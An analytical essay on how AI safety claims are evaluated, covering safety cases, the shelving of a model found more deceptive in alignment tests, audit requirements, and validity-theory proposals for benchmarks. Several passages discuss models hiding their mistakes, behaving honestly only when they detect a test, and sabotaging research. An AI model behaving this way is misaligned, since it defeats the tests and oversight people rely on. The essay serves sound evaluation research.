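The party that wants approval usually writes the safety case, so it has a reason to look only for supporting evidence. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people responsible for it had tended to assume the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years. Anthropic similarly cites its experience with earlier Claude models. That experience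 is evidence, but it gets weaker with each model that can do something its predecessors couldn't.

A partial remedy is for someone else to carry out Kane's appraisal and look for the evidence most likely to overturn the safety case. Anthropic's report contains a review by Claude, which includes the same concern thezvi raised, that training may have been fitted too closely to the alignment assessment. This criticism is useful, but a model's review of its own safety case can't count as independent.

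### Stopping a release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do.

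Holding a model back takes much less evidence than releasing it. Suppose a developer won't accept deception in more than 1% of situations. If reviewers confirm deception in 5 of 100 randomly chosen scenarios, the true rate is probably between 1.6% and 11%, so the model fails. To show that another model meets the limit, the developer needs 299 scenarios with no deception, as calculated earlier, and even those may not resemble real use.

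The two mistakes also differ in severity. If OpenAI's tests exaggerated the problem, it lost some revenue and its customers waited longer for a better model. If it had released a model that deceived people, the harm could have been much greater and harder to undo. OpenAI could therefore reasonably shelve the model without knowing exactly how often it would misbehave in use. But it would still need to check that the failures were real, for example by having people read the transcripts, because a faulty scoring program can make an honest model look deceptive.

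In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's decision to shelve the earlier model is some evidence that it takes its tests seriously, but not that the later model is safe. If OpenAI had adjusted the training until the model passed the same tests, its scores would be less informative than before. Results from tests that OpenAI didn't design are more useful, such as the model's low rate of cheating in Gray Swan's tests.

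The developer should set the cut score for any such decision before it sees the results. Anthropic's August report includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. Thezvi found the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. He thinks developers should honour their thresholds even when they believe that crossing one would be harmless in a particular case, and should need a very good reason to change a rule when a model is about to trigger it. A university that lowered its speaking requirement after seeing a favoured applicant's score would face the same objection.

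### What an audit can check

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require independent audits of large AI developers every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first US state law to require such audits (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

An audit could check whether a developer followed its own procedures, which requires test records, dates, and the names of the people who approved each decision. An audit could also check whether those procedures show that a model is safe. This requires much more, including raw transcripts, tests the developer hasn't seen, and enough expertise to propose explanations the developer overlooked. A developer could pass the first kind of audit by running a useless test exactly as its procedures require. ETS's staff may have followed their voice-matching procedure carefully, but nobody had measured how often it flagged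 innocent people.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. An AI auditor would often have to invent the rules while applying them, whereas an accountant can check a company's profits against rules already agreed.

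Secrecy causes another difficulty. METR had extensive non-public data for its November work on automated research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

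A second auditor with the same access could reduce this problem by reaching its own conclusion before seeing the first auditor's. Developers could also make narrower claims, such as that a model attempted unauthorised actions in fewer than one in a thousand internal tasks. An auditor with access to the records can check that claim, but it is much harder to say what record would prove a rating of "low" wrong.

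## Proposals to use validity theory for AI evaluation, and where they disagree

Auditors have no agreed rules for judging a rating of "low" risk. Several researchers have proposed rules for AI evaluation that borrow from validity theory. They broadly agree that evaluators should ask whether a score supports a particular claim, but they disagree about how much theory this requires. Some would let evaluators proceed once they have stated and checked their assumptions. Others think evaluators can't measure honesty or reasoning without first setting out what it consists of and how it relates to other qualities.

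### Is the claim about something observable?

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) tell evaluators to start with the claim they want to make. The claim may be about a criterion, which they define as something directly measurable, such as a model's accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook, or about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. The evaluator then asks whether the test measured what the claim is about and, if not, whether the score predicts it directly or only through a construct.

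Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If a developer claims only that its model can answer such questions, the evaluator has to check that GPQA covers the three subjects fairly and that the result holds for new questions. A claim that the model can answer scientific questions in general also needs evidence that GPQA scores predict something else, such as results on real graduate exams. Salaudeen and colleagues found no such evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA. For a claim about general reasoning, the evaluator must also show that GPQA agrees with other tests of reasoning and doesn't mainly test knowledge or memory.

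A benchmark that can't support a broad claim may therefore still support a narrow one. If a model's scores on Mathematical Olympiad problems reliably predict its scores on textbook problems, an evaluator can use the Olympiad scores to make that prediction without knowing whether either set of scores measures "reasoning". On this point, Salaudeen and colleagues agree with Lissitz and Samuelsen, two testing researchers who objected to Messick's treatment of all validity as construct validity.

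This shortcut works when the criterion is easy to observe, but in safety it often isn't. Evaluators could in principle observe whether a model will sabotage its developer's research, but they can't wait for enough cases to calculate a correlation. They have to rely on constructs such as honesty instead. Salaudeen and colleagues say that for these constructs, evaluators need an explicit map of how constructs relate to each other and to observations, which AI researchers don't yet have.

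They also advise everyone involved to decide how much risk to accept before looking at the evidence, and to demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. For example, a claim that a model reasons well enough to triage emergency patients needs independent replication, but the same claim about a puzzle game doesn't.

### Stating the assumptions

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt Kane's approach more closely. Their principle is that

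measurement + assumptions → inference,

so a score alone supports almost nothing. They give evaluators four steps:

1. Define the inference they want to draw.
2. Specify the conditions under which it would hold.
3. Gather evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the inference to what the evidence supports, then go through the steps again.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that computer vision researchers used for years to measure progress. Between 2010 and 2015, the best error rate in its yearly contest fell from 28.2% to 3.57%. Researchers wanted to infer that models had become equally good at classifying images in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka split this into three inferences: from the test images to similar images, from ImageNet to other image benchmarks, and from benchmarks to the task itself. They call the second inference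 extrapolation, though language testers normally use that term for an inference to real use.

The first inference requires that the models be independent of the test images. Years of competition on the same images might have undermined that independence, so Recht and colleagues collected a new set in the same way. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for newer models. Overfitting to the old images shouldn't have lessened over time, so this suggests that subtle differences between the two sets caused the drop. On other image benchmarks, scores also changed a lot while rankings stayed stable.

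The scoring rule weakens the last inference. A model got five guesses per image and was scored as correct if any of them matched the label. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counted as correct, but "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier" counted as an error, even if the photograph showed a dog sitting in a street. About 20% of the images had more than one plausible label.

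Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not about how often a model will be wrong elsewhere. Rankings are enough for researchers who want to track progress, but not for deciding whether a model meets a fixed limit for release. Suppose model A hides mistakes in 0.4% of tasks in a safety test and model B in 0.8%, and both rates are twice as high in real use. The ranking stays the same, but B's rate is now 1.6%, so it exceeds a 1% limit that it met in the test.

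Their other case concerns an inference from failure. In a 2017 contest, 160 teams tried to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out, using 15 years of survey data. The best model for any outcome scored only 0.23, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Such outcomes may be unpredictable, but Freiesleben and Zezulka point to other explanations. The survey had 12,942 variables for only 4,242 families, and it missed some things that mattered, such as one girl's strong support from people outside her immediate family. An evaluator who infers from failed tests that a model *can't* help with a cyberattack has the same problem, because the failures may have other explanations.

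### AI inside a language test

Burstein and LaFlair (2024), in *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet*, apply the same tradition to a different problem, tests of people in which AI writes the questions, marks the answers or watches for cheating. Both work for Duolingo, which sells the test they use as their model, the Duolingo English Test. They therefore have an interest in showing that AI-based tests can be responsible.

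They take the six steps of the TOEFL argument and attach practices from "responsible AI", a field that tries to reduce the harm AI does. For example, people review AI-written questions to check that they measure the intended skill, which supports the explanation inference. People also check a program's decisions about cheating, even when the program rarely raises false alarms. AI developers could use similar reviews, since they often have models write and grade safety tests.

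Burstein and LaFlair distinguish direct harms, which make scores less valid, from indirect ones, such as the energy AI uses or the jobs it replaces. Indirect harms don't make scores wrong, so a test with an excellent validity argument could still cause them. Their proposal is a framework with examples, and they don't test whether following it improves scores or reduces harm.

### Does an evaluator need a theory first?

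Most people roughly agree on what it means to classify an image, but they agree much less on what reasoning or honesty means. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that researchers should define such constructs before writing a benchmark. A nomological network, a term from Cronbach and Meehl, is a set of stated relationships that connect constructs to each other and to things people can observe. On this account, these relationships give a construct its meaning.

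Cronbach and Meehl used temperature to show how such a web develops. People first judged heat by touch. They found that the expansion of mercury roughly agreed with touch and gave more regular results, and physicists later explained why. The thermometer then replaced touch as the standard, although its agreement with touch was what had first justified using it.

For a reasoning benchmark, Freiesleben would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human mental abilities. The theory divides reasoning into narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism, and relates it to other abilities. Researchers would write a benchmark for each task and combine the results into a reasoning score. They would then check across many models that this score correlates with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. If it did not show this pattern, they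 would have to revise the benchmarks or the theory.

The correlations can't show whether the benchmarks or the theory are at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers are still learning to make good ones. That is reasonable for now, but a researcher who always blames the benchmark will never discover that the theory is wrong. There is already some evidence against applying the human theory to models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, describes how Ilić and Gignac tried to explain the scores of 591 language models using abilities from this theory, couldn't get an acceptable fit, and settled for two broad factors. Kearns thinks it is misguided to import whole theories of human thought and would rather build up from the data. Freiesleben accepts that the theory may need changing,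 but wants to start with it so that "reasoning" means roughly what readers of a score will take it to mean.

The dispute with Kane is narrower than Freiesleben's title suggests. Kane also thought that claims about theoretical constructs typically need a network, and Freiesleben and Zezulka list a theory of the construct as an extra condition for claims about a language model's capabilities. Kane and Freiesleben differ mostly on where to begin. Kane starts with what someone wants to conclude from a score, and Freiesleben objects that this gives little help in working out what the score measures.

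*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations and well-made arguments can be evidence of this, but validity is a fact about the test. Freiesleben finds this definition too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning beyond behaving as if it reasoned. Researchers who study models' internal workings have found mechanisms for narrow abilities such as addition, but he doesn't think they have found one for anything as broad as reasoning.

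### "This model is honest"

Suppose the developer whose model hid a mistake in 2 of 500 simulated office tasks now announces that the model is honest. The developer's evaluators would do different work depending on which account they followed.

Evaluators following Kane would ask what customers will do with the claim. If customers will stop checking the model's bookkeeping, the evaluators have to defend every step from the 500 transcripts to that use. They would probably have to narrow the claim to "this model rarely hides its own mistakes in office tasks of under an hour", which they can defend without settling what honesty is. But Kane's method leaves them to decide what honesty includes, so they might never test whether the model flatters its users or overstates its confidence.

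Under Cronbach and Meehl's account, a developer would first write that list, along with what honesty should and shouldn't be related to. For example, an honest model should admit mistakes whether or not anyone can check, and a model shouldn't score higher merely because it knows more. The developer would then test many models. If models that admit mistakes are no more likely to admit doubt, "honest" covers two separate tendencies, and the developer should report them separately.

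On Borsboom's account, the evaluators have to show that honesty exists in these models and produces the scores. They might look for internal activity that differs between truthful reports and concealment, suppress it, and see whether the model hides more mistakes. If the rate was low because the model recognized the test, the test wouldn't be a valid measure of honesty, however well its scores agreed with those of other tests.

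The hard case is a model that is honest only when it detects a test. It would do well on every honesty test it recognised, so the correlations could match the theory's predictions. Evaluators using a nomological network would catch it only if they had included a prediction about unwatched behaviour and found a way to check it. Those following Kane would catch it if they thought to list evaluation awareness as a rebuttal. Those using Borsboom's definition would have to consider the possibility, because the definition concerns what causes the scores.

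This is a reason for safety evaluators to take the causal account more seriously than Freiesleben does, though they don't have to accept all of it. They can test whether evaluation awareness changes the score without first proving that honesty is a single thing inside the model.

AI developers can also create groups that ought to differ, which psychologists could rarely do, and check whether a test distinguishes them. Cronbach and Meehl suggested comparing such groups. In one example, two researchers checked a scale of attitudes towards the church by comparing church members with people who didn't attend. A developer could train some copies of a model to hide mistakes and leave others alone. If an honesty test can't distinguish the two groups, it is a poor test on any of the three accounts. If it can, the developer has some evidence that changing the tendency to hide mistakes changes the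 score, as Borsboom requires. The test might still miss a model that learned to hide mistakes without being deliberately trained to, and did so more subtly.

### Estimating capabilities from 4,395 models

To check a network, researchers need to estimate capabilities from many models' scores. Psychologists usually do this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did for safety benchmarks. Kearns argues that factor analysis is misleading when applied to language models. Large models do better at almost everything, so the main "capability" it finds may be little more than size. Some computer scientists use a related method, principal component analysis, which doesn't account for measurement error, so if one benchmark has confusing instructions, their effect ends up in the capability estimates.

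Kearns's structured capabilities model deals with both problems. Each capability depends partly on size, measured by the number of adjustable values in the model:

capability = *w* × log(size) + a part that size doesn't explain.

Each benchmark score is then a weighted sum of the capabilities plus an error specific to that benchmark. Kearns first converts the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped curve that accuracy tends to follow as models grow, then estimates the weights from the converted scores.

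The data are the scores of 4,395 publicly available models on 19 tasks, such as spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The table compares three versions of the analysis, each with five factors.

| Version | Share of common variation explained by the largest factors | Error of fit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, size left out | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| S-shaped curve, size left out | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
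| S-shaped curve, size included (the structured capabilities model) | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the top row was a stand-in for size, and that including size reveals this. The middle row casts doubt on that explanation, because the factor had already broken up when Kearns changed the shape of the curve. Size also explained only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor, so the factor probably reflected other things too.

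Including size made the fit slightly worse by the measure in the table, but it improved AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that weigh how probable a model makes the data against how complicated the model is.

Kearns also left out one task at a time and used the estimated capabilities to predict the top fifth of scores on it. The average squared error was 1.156 for the new model, compared with 1.473 for principal component analysis and 3.561 for size alone. The new model predicted better than principal component analysis on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in their average error wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of that difference came from a single task.

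The structured capabilities model is therefore a sensible idea with modest support so far. All 19 tasks are multiple choice, and none concerns safety, where Kearns thinks such methods are needed more urgently.

### Do methods for people work on models?

The main objection to these proposals is that psychologists developed many of the proposed methods on large groups of separate people, whereas AI models share training data, developers copy and slightly retrain them, and new versions soon replace old ones. Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, which would make the available models a biased sample.

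Near-identical models can make evidence look much stronger than it is. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and kept only 591 after removing redundant ones. Suppose two honesty tests correlate 0.5 across 200 models. If the models are independent, the 95% interval for the true correlation is about 0.39 to 0.60. If they are 20 near-identical copies of each of 10 models, they amount to only about 10 independent cases, and the interval widens to about −0.19 to 0.86, so the evaluator can't tell whether the tests agree at all. Kearns removed only models with incomplete results, so Kearns's 4,395 models probably amount to far fewer independent cases.

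Another difficulty applies to people too. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued that statistics about differences between people reveal very little about what happens within one person. Suppose people at John's level of intelligence have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. John might get it right on 70% of attempts, or 70% of people like him might always get it right and the rest always get it wrong. Ordinary test data look the same either way. To find out which is true, a researcher would have to ask John the same question many times and wipe his memory after each attempt.

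Evaluators can do this with a language model by restarting it, so the ease of copying models is partly an advantage. In METR's repeated runs, a model succeeded nearly every time or failed nearly every time on most tasks, so a model with a 70% success rate can still fail almost always on some group of tasks.

Two qualities can also be related differently across individuals than within one individual. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but a typist who speeds up makes more. Similarly, models that do well on one honesty test may also do well on another, yet training a model to improve on the first might not improve its score on the second. To find out, a developer has to train the model and give it both tests.

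Researchers can reduce some of the problems with the population itself by removing near-copies, including known differences such as size in the analysis, and checking whether results hold for both older and newer models, as Desai and colleagues did. Freiesleben and Zezulka agree with Sühr and colleagues that researchers shouldn't simply give human tests to language models, but they think the methods for justifying inferences can still transfer.

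Evaluators can apply much of the method to a single model. Factor analysis, correlations between benchmarks and the item difficulties in item response theory require a population of models, but Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions for generalization concern the sample of test questions, so they can be applied to one model. Experts can regrade one model's transcripts to check the scoring. Evaluators can compare its behaviour with and without signs that it is being tested, and its developer can monitor it during a limited release. The decision to release the model depends on the harm it could do, regardless of what other models are like.

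New versions of a model are a harder problem because they limit how long the evidence stays valid. If the new version will do the same work, evaluators can keep their evidence that the tasks resemble that work. They should recheck the grading, since the new version may write differently. They also have to repeat the evaluation-awareness experiments and the monitoring of real use, because a small change in training can alter how a model behaves when nothing suggests that it is being checked.
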